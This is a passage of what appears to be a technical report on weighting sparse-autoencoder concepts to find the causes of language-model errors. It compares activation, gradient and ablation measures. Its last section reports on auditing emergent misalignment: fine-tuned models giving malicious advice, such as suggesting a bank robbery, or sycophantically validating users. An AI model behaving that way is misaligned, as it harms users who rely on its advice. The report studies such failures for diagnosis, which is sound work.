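A weighted average can depend on very few items. If the item scores are independent and all have variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ²·Σw²/(Σw)². A plain average of n items has variance σ²/n. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Applied to the six items, it gives the following.

| Weighting | Concept score | Calculation | Effective sample size |
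|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.50 | 4² / 4 | 4 |
| Activation | 0.70 | 10² / 30 | 3.3 |
| Absolute causal | 0.25 | 4² / 10 | 1.6 |

The lowest score, the one most likely to attract a developer's attention, is based on less than two items' worth of data. If the item scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard error is 0.40, compared with 0.25 for frequency weighting. Six items are too few to draw conclusions from anyway, but uneven weights also increase the standard error on large benchmarks.

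Requiring a minimum number of active items does not solve the problem. Suppose an analyst scores only concepts active on at least 50 items. A concept active on exactly 50, with a weight of 1 on 49 of them and 50 on the last, would pass, but its effective sample size is 99²/2,549, or about 3.8. A minimum effective sample size would exclude this concept.

The formula treats the weights as exact, but causal weights from gradients contain errors, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The formula also counts near-duplicate questions as independent evidence.

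*CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of similar failures, uses the term differently. It gives each item a probability of belonging to each group and defines a group's effective size as the sum of the probabilities for that group. For 100 items that each have a probability of 0.1, this gives 10, the expected number of members. The formula above gives 100, because it counts every item fully when the weights are equal, however small they are.

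### The trap in loss gradients

Using gradients of the loss as causal weights can make nearly every concept look like a weakness. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, and its derivative with respect to that answer's logit is −(1 − p). The size of this derivative is 0.01 when p = 0.99 and 0.9 when p = 0.1. A concept with the same effect on the logits in both cases would therefore get 90 times as much weight on the item the model got wrong.

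Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, state the relationship exactly:

gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p/(1 − p))

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of the correct answer. It equals the correct logit minus a smooth maximum of the other logits, so with only two answers it is the margin. The loss gradient is thus the gradient of something very like the margin, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the model did on the item. Using it in an analysis of errors is therefore close to putting the item score into the weights.

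Suppose the model answers half the items correctly with p = 0.99 and the other half incorrectly with p = 0.1, and a concept shifts the log-odds equally on all of them. Its score is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 0.01. Any concept unrelated to success will get the same score on a benchmark where the model's accuracy is 50%.

Taking the loss on the model's own answer changes the bias but doesn't remove it. The factor is then small whenever the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong, so confident mistakes almost disappear from the average, though they are often the ones a developer most wants to find.

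The simplest remedy is to use the margin, whose derivative with respect to the correct logit is 1 on every item. Dupre la Tour and Mossing get a similar effect by subtracting the attribution for an acceptable completion from the attribution for a failed one. Two answers to the same prompt share the normalising term that turns logits into probabilities, so this term cancels in the difference between their log-probabilities. For one-token answers, the result is exactly a difference of logits. For longer completions, the term stops cancelling after the first token that differs, because the model is then continuing two different texts.

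An analyst who has stored only loss gradients can compare each concept's score with the average score of the other concepts. In the example, the typical score is 0.01. A concept with ten times as much influence on the successes would score 0.10, which is low in isolation but high compared with the rest. This comparison removes the bias that all concepts share. But the successes still have little weight, so a few badly estimated effects on failed items can easily outweigh them.

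Yu and colleagues show how much the factor can matter, although they scored training documents rather than concepts. They taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer had come from. On one dataset, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the relevant documents with the ordinary loss and 35% with the log-odds. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the 35% to 100%. The facts were in a few tokens that the model predicted confidently, and the ordinary loss gave those tokens almost no weight.

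### Frequency and effect per occurrence

All the scores so far divide by the total weight, which removes frequency. If somebody added a second copy of every item on which a concept is active, S(c) would stay the same. A plain sum, such as the total weight on failed items, would double:

Σ w(c,i)·(1 − m(i)) = total weight × (1 − S(c))

The two figures can rank concepts in opposite orders. Take a benchmark of 10,000 items with one rare concept and one common one.

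| Concept | Share of items | Added failure rate | Errors caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1% (100 items) | 0.40 | 40 |
| Common | 50% (5,000 items) | 0.02 | 100 |

The rare concept raises the failure rate twenty times as much when it occurs, but the common one causes more than twice as many errors overall. This causal claim is justified only if the added failure rate comes from an intervention, or at least from a comparison that adjusts for difficulty and other concepts.

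The baseline for the failure rate also matters. Each added rate in the table is the failure rate on items with the concept minus the rate on items without it. If the analyst used the overall average as the baseline instead, the common concept would partly be compared with itself, since it is active on half of the items in that average. Its added rate would fall from 0.02 to 0.01 and its total from 100 errors to 50, while the rare concept's total would hardly change. The covariance between weights and item scores has this flaw too, because it measures deviations from the overall average.

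Epidemiologists have long handled the same trade-off with the population attributable fraction, the share of all cases of a disease that would disappear if nobody were exposed to a risk factor. *Population attributable fraction* explains that a dangerous but rare factor can have little impact on a population, while a slight risk can matter for public health if many people are exposed to it. If the model in the example makes 3,000 errors in total, the attributable fractions are 1.3% for the rare concept and 3.3% for the common one.

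These fractions do not add up across factors. *Reducing low birth weight* notes that one case can be attributable to several overlapping risks, and combines the fractions by multiplying the shares that would remain. Two factors with fractions of 60% each then account for 84% of cases, whereas addition would give 120%. This calculation needs assumptions about how the factors combine, and SAE concepts overlap in ways that are hard to predict. If either of two concepts can sustain a wrong answer alone, ablating them one at a time will give both a total of zero. It is therefore unwise to add up the errors caused by a list of concepts and present the sum as a share of all errors.

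### Prevalence and reliability in image recognition

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, separated frequency from performance in this way for image classifiers. For each class, they broke down a network's late-layer activations into a small set of concepts, then used integrated gradients to estimate each concept's importance for each image. They needed the second step because a concept such as grass may help describe the network's activations on a picture of a St Bernard without helping the network recognise the dog.

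They then recorded the most important concept for each image. A concept's prevalence is how often it is the most important, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. In this report's terms, each image has a weight of 1 for its most important concept and 0 for all others, so reliability is S(c) and prevalence is the total weight.

For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A concept for a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. A developer who looked only at reliability would start with the pile, even though it can be the most important concept in at most 10% of the images. If the network were 90% accurate on the peel images (an invented figure), 1,000 images would include 90 errors where the peel was the most important concept and at most 60 where the pile was. The peel texture also led the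 network to classify an orange as a lemon, so the same concept can contribute to correct predictions in one class and errors in another.

Assigning each image to a single concept makes the results easy to read, and the prevalences add up to 100%. However, a concept that always comes second gets no score. This is tolerable with a handful of concepts per class, but with an SAE of 16,000 concepts, a few generic ones could come first on most items and hide the rest.

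Other tools for finding groups of errors also have to balance a group's size against its severity. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) looks for groups that are both large and much worse than average. It rejects a weighted sum of the two, because users would have no good way to choose the weights, and proposes that they fix one quantity and search on the other. *HiBug2* (2025) describes each group by its average performance and its number of items, and points out that a large group's performance is more likely to hold on new data. For concepts, too, reporting both numbers seems better than combining them.

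### Repair, risk and benchmark design

For repair, the total is the better guide to what to fix first, because it is the maximum number of errors a fix could remove. In the example, that favours the common concept. The effect per occurrence shows how precise the fix would have to be. Changing the rare concept affects 100 items to correct 40 errors, while changing the common one affects 5,000 items to correct 100 and so could break many more correct answers. A developer might reasonably start with the rare concept for that reason.

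Editing a concept can move the margin a lot without repairing many answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested concepts chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting false answers. The median activation frequency of these concepts was 58%, compared with about 0.13% for their own selection. Editing the HalluSAE concepts at the last token of the prompt moved the margin about eleven times as much, but 3,650 edits repaired only five answers and broke nine. A developer should therefore rank repairs by the net number of answers corrected rather than by total influence on the margin.

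Risk assessment also needs frequency, which has to be measured in real use. If the rare concept is active in 10% of users' requests instead of 1%, it will cause errors in 4% of all requests, while the common concept causes errors in at most 2%, however often it appears. An analyst should record the effect per occurrence separately and multiply it by the concept's frequency in deployment. The seriousness of the errors also matters, since forty wrong drug doses are worse than a hundred misspelt names.

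A benchmark's designer chooses how often each concept appears, so a concept's total effect mostly reflects that choice. The effect per occurrence shows which concepts deserve more questions, and a separate measure should show whether the benchmark has enough of them. Bohacek and colleagues use a coverage score, which divides a concept's total activation by the average total over all concepts, so 1 means typical coverage. But a concept with large activations can score 1 with very few items, so the effective sample size is a better check. If item scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 100 equally weighted items bring the standard error of a concept's score down to 5 percentage points.

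### Variance, cost and comparability

The figure for the common concept is much less certain than it looks. If the model fails 30% of the items that lack a given concept, comparing items with and without that concept gives these standard errors.

| Concept | Added failure rate | Errors caused |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 40 ± 5 |
| Common | 0.02 ± 0.009 | 100 ± 46 |

The common concept's added rate has the smaller standard error, but multiplying the rate by 5,000 items magnifies that standard error. The difference of 60 errors between the two concepts is only 1.3 standard errors, so we can't tell from these data which concept causes more errors. Multiplying also magnifies any bias. If imperfect adjustment for difficulty leaves an error of one percentage point in both rates, the rare concept's total changes by 1 and the common concept's by 50.

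Both figures come from the same data, and dividing by the total weight takes almost no computation. The number of interventions needed for a trustworthy result does differ. An analyst who ablates each concept on 100 of its items can expect to find 40 errors caused by the rare concept but only two caused by the common one. Frequency is easier to measure because it requires no correct answers or grading, and, as Bohacek and colleagues note, the SAE adds only about one projection at a single layer to each forward pass. It therefore makes sense to estimate frequency on a large sample of text, estimate the effect per occurrence on a smaller set of graded items, and multiply the two.

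Averages are also easier to compare between models. The scale of the activations differs between dictionaries. It affects a total of activation weights but cancels in S(c). Totals also depend on how finely an SAE divides a subject. Suppose a "dates" concept in one model is active on 1,000 items and causes 100 errors, while another model's SAE splits it into "years" and "months", with 500 items and 50 errors each. The added failure rate is 0.10 for all three concepts, but totals would rank "dates" higher in the first model's list than "years" or "months" in the second's, although both models have the same weakness. Changes in margin also depend on scale, because some models produce larger logits than others, but a count of repaired and broken answers has the same meaning for every model.

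No formula helps if the two dictionaries contain different concepts, which can happen even when both come from the same model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs from separate training runs. On average, 47 of the 50 most important concepts in one SAE had no match in the other, compared with about 27 of 50 concepts chosen at random. They trace this to massive activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance in the internal states along a single direction. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different set of concepts, and these dominate the ranking by importance. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Without such a correction, a difference between two models' lists of top concepts may be due to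 the SAEs alone.

For activation weights, the analyst can avoid the mismatch by using one SAE for both models, which gives each item the same weights in both. This doesn't work for causal weights, because the analyst can only ablate a concept in a model that contains it.

### Choosing a weight

Analysts often begin with frequency because it requires no intervention. SAEfarer, a tool for exploring text classifiers, ranks concepts using counts of the correct and incorrect predictions on the texts that activate them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that this ranking ignores how strong the activations are and does not show whether a concept affected the predictions. The ranking can still produce a shortlist, and the analyst can then run ablations on the concepts that matter for the decision.

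| Question | Weight | Divide by total weight? | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the model when the concept is present? | Frequency | Yes | One graded run |
| How accurate is it when the concept is strongly active? | Activation | Yes | One graded run |
| Did the concept's influence fall mostly on failures? | Absolute change in margin | Yes | Ablations or gradients |
| How much does the concept help, and how much does it harm? | Positive and negative changes in margin, kept apart | No, report two totals | Ablations or gradients |
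| Which concepts distinguish failures from successes? | Diagnostic | Depends on the measure | One graded run, plus difficulty estimates |
| Which repair would correct the most errors? | None; count answers repaired and broken | No | Ablations and regrading |
| How many errors will the concept cause in use? | Added failure rate × frequency in use | Yes, then multiply | Ablations, regrading and a sample of real requests |
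| Does a benchmark test the concept enough? | Frequency or activation, without item scores | No, report the effective sample size | One ungraded run |

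## Whether activity and correlation predict causal effect

Analysts could use activation weights, and skip the gradients and ablations that causal weights require, if the most active concepts were usually the ones that changed the answer. Several studies comparing activity or correlation with the effects of interventions suggest that low activity is a good reason to rule a concept out, but high activity is a poor guide to how much a concept matters. A concept's correlation with the output can even have the opposite sign from its effect.

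### Masking the most active concepts

The simplest test is to remove the most active concepts and count how many answers stay correct. Shu and colleagues did this with SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short phrases from a passage of about 120 words. They kept only questions that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They ranked the concepts once by average activation and once by GradSAE's product of activation and slope. For each ranking, they set the top concepts to zero at every token and counted the answers that still matched exactly.

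| Concepts masked | Exact matches left, ranked by activation | Exact matches left, ranked by activation × slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 92% | 51% |
| 20 | 85% | 39% |
| 30 | 75% | 38% |
| About 51 | 53% | 31% |

Masking the single most influential concept did more damage than masking the 20 most active ones. Only 18% of the roughly 51 most active concepts were also among the 51 most influential. The results for Llama 3 8B were similar but less extreme. Masking its ten most active concepts left 80% of the answers intact, while masking its ten most influential left 58%. The gap grew in later layers of Gemma. At layer 31, masking the longest list of most active concepts left 70% of the answers intact, compared with 7% for the longest list of most influential ones.

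Activity still carried some information about causal effect. Masking the least active concepts left about 98% of the answers unchanged, and masking enough of the most active ones destroyed almost half.

Two questions about the same passage shared 90% of their most active concepts but only 50% of their most influential ones. The passage makes up most of the prompt, so average activation mainly describes the passage, while a concept's influence also depends on the question. On reading-comprehension benchmarks, activation weighting therefore gives nearly the same weights to two questions about a passage even when the model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly, and the concept scores can't show what made the second question harder.

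The experiment used only correct answers, so it shows which concepts supported successes but not whether the same ranking would find the causes of mistakes. The influential concepts also gave little control over the model's answers. Shu and colleagues replaced the top concepts for one question with those from another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer in at most 8% of cases with the influential concepts and 5% with the active ones.

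### Input and output concepts

One reason for the mismatch is that many concepts mainly detect something in the text and have little direct effect on the next word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. For each concept, they found the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most when projected onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the concept's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score comes from an intervention. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," added a very large amount of the concept, and measured the change in

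(1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. A concept with a high output score makes the model produce the words associated with its direction.

Input and output scores were computed for 100 random concepts from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few concepts scored high on both. For example, a concept at layer 8 activates strongly on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Amplifying it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A concept for "hair" at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of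 zero, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

The Competency Gaps analysis of Gemma 2 2B used layer 20 of 26, which is in the range where the tokens that activate a concept usually differ from those it promotes. A label based on activating texts may therefore describe such a concept's context accurately but predict its effect on the answer poorly.

Choosing concepts by output score improved steering. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the intended tokens. Removing the roughly 60% of concepts with output scores below 0.01 raised this by about 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, since the output score and the measure of success depend on the same 20 tokens.

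AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. On Gemma 2 9B, selection raised the SAE's score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare with AxBench's published SAE scores, 0.191 and 0.140, rather than their own run without selection. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 at both layers.

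An output score is one number per concept, measured on one prompt at an extreme strength, so an analyst can't use it to tell whether the concept affected a particular answer. This makes it unsuitable as a causal weight for saliency weighting. It could help an analyst who has found a weakness decide which concepts are worth steering.

Correlation is similarly limited as a way to choose concepts for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the concepts with the highest statistical scores was consistently suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Concepts whose directions were similar to a probe's tended to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones. A likely reason is that the SAE had split one concept into several, so a short list of top scorers would omit some of them.

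### Why correlations do not determine an effect

A better statistic or more data would not generally help, because ordinary prompts don't reveal how a model responds to internal states they never produce. In the simplest example from Guo and colleagues, the internal state has two numbers that are equal on every ordinary prompt, H = (X, X), and the model's output is the second number. In the records, the output rises by 1 whenever the first number rises by 1, so a probe that uses the first number has a coefficient of 1. But if an analyst adds 1 to only the first number, the output doesn't change.

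It is easy to construct other models that would produce the same records. Let the output be

a × (first number) + (1 − a) × (second number)

On every ordinary prompt this equals X, whatever a is. But adding 1 to only the first number changes the output by a, which could be 3, 0 or −5. Collecting more prompts does not help determine a as long as the two numbers remain equal.

Real internal states have thousands of numbers, and n prompts can differ along at most n − 1 independent directions. In the experiments below, over 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions along which the prompts in a group differed, partly because each group had at most eleven prompts. Larger groups would cover more directions, but covering a direction is not enough to predict the effect of an edit along it if the model's response is curved.

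An analyst with access to the model can avoid the problem by computing a gradient, which measures the slope in any direction, including directions in which the prompts never varied.

### Three sources of the gap

A linear probe can be turned into a prediction about an intervention by multiplying its coefficient by the change in activation. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between this prediction and the attribution, meaning the gradient-based estimate averaged over prompts, has exactly three parts:

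probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual appears when the output is a curved function of the activation, because a straight line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term appears when other parts of the state vary with the concept on ordinary prompts but stay fixed during the intervention, as in the example above. The covariance appears when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. This can happen with ablation, which makes a large change where the concept is strong and none where it is absent. Steering by a fixed amount makes the same change everywhere, so the covariance is zero.

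They give a small example of each. The last column of the table adds the exact result of the intervention.

| Main source of the gap | Example | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1 equally often; the output is x³; add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | The state is (X, X); the output is the second number; add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
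| Edit–gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2 equally often; the output is x²/4; set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last example, the probe's prediction is correct and the attribution's is twice the true value, because the slope falls as x approaches zero. The three terms explain why the two predictions differ, but only a real intervention can show which is closer to the actual effect.

### Predictions compared with real interventions

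Guo and colleagues made that comparison on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included capitals, languages, antonyms and simple arithmetic. They chose concepts using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. To find concepts by observation, they mainly used FDFI, a statistical importance test that allows for correlations between concepts.

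| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Correct sign for ablations: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Correlation with ablation effects: gradient | Correlation: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

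The first column is for steering by a fixed amount. For a typical concept, the attribution was about 3% to 5% of the effect the probe predicted. Noise in the coefficients could make this ratio look small, so Saliency Weighting simulated the effect of noise alone. The median ratio in those simulations was 7% to 23%, and none of the 20,000 simulations for each model gave a ratio as low as the observed one.

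Saliency Weighting tested the attribution's and the probe's predictions by steering along 380 directions chosen for their large probe coefficients. The attribution was closer to the measured effect in all 380 cases. However, the steering steps were tiny, typically changing the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a gradient should be accurate at that scale.

The probe's 17–35% sign agreement is worse than a coin toss partly because of how "Saliency Weighting" counts errors. The probe used only the final token, so if a concept was active earlier in the prompt but not at the end, the probe predicted no change, and this was counted as a wrong sign. The low figures therefore don't mean that reversing the probe's signs would give good predictions.

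A more relevant test for saliency weighting used each concept's activation averaged over the prompt, as the Competency Gaps method does. Probes based on these averages almost always predicted some change when a concept was ablated. But their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% of the concepts in Llama and about half of those in Gemma-2-9B, and the attribution was typically only 6–17% as large as the predicted change. Some of the sign disagreements are probably noise. In the separate steering analysis, which used the final-token probe, the coefficient and attribution had different signs for 27 of the 141 FDFI-selected concepts for which both were clearly different from zero.

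The gradient-based attribution also became less accurate as steering steps grew. When the amount added equaled a concept's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected concepts. At five times the maximum, this happened for 65% to 74%. Among 28 combinations of model and task, the concept with the largest attribution also had the strongest steering response in all 28 at steps of one standard deviation, in 16 at the maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum. Random guessing would succeed in about 3. An analyst who plans to steer strongly should therefore measure the effect at that strength.

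### Choosing sets of concepts

Analysts often edit several concepts at once, so Guo and colleagues also compared rules for choosing sets of up to ten. They ablated each set on prompts that the attribution rule had not used and measured the size of the average effect. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. In 24 of the 28, they also had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference in mean activation between high and low outputs.

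Some of the rules did badly because they chose concepts that were rarely active. The sets of concepts with the largest probe coefficients had average effects of less than 0.03 standard deviations in every model, compared with 0.3 to 2.2 for attribution. Attribution still did better than correlation, rank tests and coefficients when each effect was divided by the size of the edit, so inactivity doesn't fully explain the difference.

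FDFI was much harder to beat. Attribution had the larger average effect in three of the four models, but in Gemma-2-2B its effect was 0.21 standard deviations smaller. Across all the models, attribution led by 0.49, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.44 when the tasks were resampled. These data therefore don't establish that using gradients yields better sets than a careful observational method. The researchers designed the comparison after seeing their main results but before running it.

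The comparison also ignored whether an ablation raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer, and it did not count repaired answers, so it does not show which rule is better for reducing errors.

### When attribution methods agree with one another

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, reach a less favourable conclusion about attribution. They trained two probes to classify short movie reviews as positive or negative from the last-token activations of an SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The linear probe had an accuracy of 76%, and the other, a small neural network, had an accuracy of 74%.

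They then applied three attribution methods to each probe: SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), integrated gradients, and activation times slope. To find the true effects, they steered 116 concepts one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

For the neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The correlation between activation times slope and effect size was not significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the methods predicted the direction of the effects (correlations of −0.16 to −0.03). For the linear probe, all three methods give the same scores by definition, so their agreement there is uninformative.

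The failure to predict direction may come partly from how they averaged the scores. With a linear probe, a concept's average score is

probe weight × (average activation in the test reviews − average activation in the background reviews)

The background is a random sample of 100 reviews from the same dataset, so the expected difference between the two averages is zero. The sign of the measured difference depends largely on which reviews were sampled, so the score can't reliably indicate direction even if the probe's weight is correct. The probe's weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects, which suggests that the averaging lost information contained in the weights.

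Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem. Across all concepts, they also predicted the size of an effect much better than the averaged scores did, with a correlation of 0.41 for the linear probe compared with −0.27. This was mainly because they distinguished active concepts from inactive ones, which an analyst can do without any attribution. Many concepts with high average scores were inactive in any given review, so ablating them did nothing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed considered only active concepts, the correlations were 0.20 for the individual scores and 0.29 for the averaged scores. The individual scores remained better at predicting direction, but their correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes.

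### Inserted and deleted words

A low correlation is hard to interpret when nobody knows which concepts should matter, so Xie and Al-Moubayed edited reviews to create a known cause. They either deleted a review's only sentiment word or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral review. They then tested whether the attribution scores could identify the concepts whose activation had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed concept scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

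SHAP scores for individual reviews reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the gap did not arise because deletions left the model's output unchanged. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many concepts, each changing too little to detect.

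The position of the edits may also matter. The inserted clause came at the end of the review, close to the token whose activations were used, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. A fair comparison would delete and insert the same word at the same place. If the asymmetry remained, it would be a concern for error analysis, because some mistakes happen when a model fails to represent something in the question.

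### How both results can be true

The two studies differ mainly in which output they attributed. Guo and colleagues calculated the gradient of the language model's output and then measured that same output. Xie and Al-Moubayed also measured the language model's output, but they attributed the output of a probe, so their gradients did not pass through the later layers of GPT-2.

A probe can rely on information that the model doesn't use. Suppose positive reviews contain more exclamation marks. The probe might give a large weight to an "exclamation mark" concept, and all three attribution methods would correctly identify this concept as important to the probe. Their results would agree because all three explain the same classifier. But steering the concept might not change GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful".

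The results for GPT-2 small are consistent with this explanation. Guo and colleagues used gradients of the model's own output and found a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and measured ablation effects, although with a different SAE and different tasks. They also predicted the effect on each prompt separately, while the correlations of 0.20 to 0.28 compare averages over many reviews. Repeating the sentiment experiment with gradients of the "wonderful" minus "awful" difference itself could show how much of the mismatch is due to the probe.

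In diagnostic weighting, if an analyst trains a probe to predict failures and then explains it with integrated gradients or SHAP, the explanation still describes the probe. Neither a more sophisticated explanation nor agreement between several explanations makes the probe's coefficients causal weights.

### Using activity to find candidates

The experiments support using activity and correlation to select concepts for further study, but not to estimate their effects. Filtering by activity is safe for zero ablation, which has no effect on inactive concepts, but not for steering, because the concept the model needed may have been inactive. FDFI's performance suggests that careful observational methods can also produce good shortlists. Gradient estimates for shortlisted concepts still need checking by ablation because, although their signs were usually right, their correlations with the measured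 effects were only about 0.6 in the Gemma models.

None of these papers tested concept scores. They measured effects on log-probabilities, on answers that were already correct, or on the words a model produced. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters. A direct test would calculate S(c) for the same concepts with activation weights and again with causal weights, edit the lowest-scoring concepts under each weighting on new items, and count the answers repaired and broken. The test would need a large benchmark, because editing one concept rarely changes whether an answer is correct.

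## Three audits of model failures

Three audits began with a model's failures and worked back to the concepts that might explain them, whereas most of the experiments described so far began with correct answers or with prompts unrelated to failure. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied malicious and overly agreeable replies. Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, studied a very small model's mistakes about who received an object.

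| Audit | How they ranked concepts | Intervention | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Difference in attribution between failed and acceptable replies | Steering in both directions | Top concepts by difference in activation |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Probes for errors, without concepts tied to format | Lowering or raising one concept | Random active concepts |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Difference in mean activation between failures and successes | Ablation | Raw internal states and new sets of prompts |

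### Malicious and overly agreeable replies

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. To find the concepts behind this, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, averaged each concept's activation over 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million concepts by how much the average rose. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 concepts and graded its answers. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they tried a range of steering strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

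The strongest concept, which Wang and colleagues called "toxic persona", ranked tenth by activation increase. But only four of the ten strongest concepts ranked in the top 100, and one ranked 573rd. A developer who could test only the top 100 by steering would have missed the other six. The method also needs a well-behaved version of the model to compare against. Wang and colleagues describe their setting as relatively easy to audit because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it easily and had a grader that could detect it.

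Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted a ranking that needs only the failing model and selects concepts for their likely effect. They started with a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of replies, each with one misaligned and one acceptable reply to the same prompt. A second case used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each pair, they computed every concept's attribution to the failed reply and subtracted its attribution to the acceptable one. They averaged these differences over prompt tokens and pairs, then kept the 100 concepts with the largest averages.

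### What pairing cancels

The two replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the model's internal states at the prompt's tokens are identical. Only the gradient differs. In the notation of the attribution formula, the difference at one token is

δ_failed − δ_acceptable = −((g_failed − g_acceptable)·d)((a − ā)·d)

The second factor, the amount of the concept relative to average, is the same for both replies. The first factor is zero for any concept that makes both replies more likely by the same amount. An invented example shows how this changes the ranking.

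| Concept | Amount above average | Slope of loss, failed reply | Slope of loss, acceptable reply | Attribution, failed reply | Difference in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "English text" | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Outrage" | 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ranking concepts by the difference removes "English text", which comes first in a ranking by the failed reply alone because it helps the model write any English reply.

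Pairing also removes the hard-question confound, since every prompt contributes one failure and one success. Activation weighting couldn't tell concepts apart on such data if it used only the prompt's activations. It would give equal weights to the two replies, whose item scores are 0 and 1, so every concept active on the prompts would score exactly 0.5. The gradient makes it possible to distinguish the concepts.

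The formula can also attribute part of a failure to a concept's absence. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the concepts whose activation had fallen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, which a ranking by increases ignores. The one that fell furthest seems to represent the model's usual assistant manner. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and incoherence was also below 1%. Suppose such a concept is 2 units below average on a prompt, and each unit of it would raise the loss on the failed reply by 0.5. Its attribution is −(0.5)(−2) = 1, so the formula correctly treats its absence as contributing to the failure. This works only if the average comes from text or a model in which the concept has its normal strength. If the average comes from the fine-tuned model, where the concept may be weak everywhere, the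 shortfall could disappear.

The subtraction leaves any consistent difference between the failed and acceptable replies, including ones the analyst doesn't care about. If misaligned replies also tend to be more emphatic, concepts for emphatic language will rank highly. Pairs also exist only for prompts on which the model behaves both ways, because a question it always gets wrong has no acceptable reply to subtract.

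### The "provocative" concept

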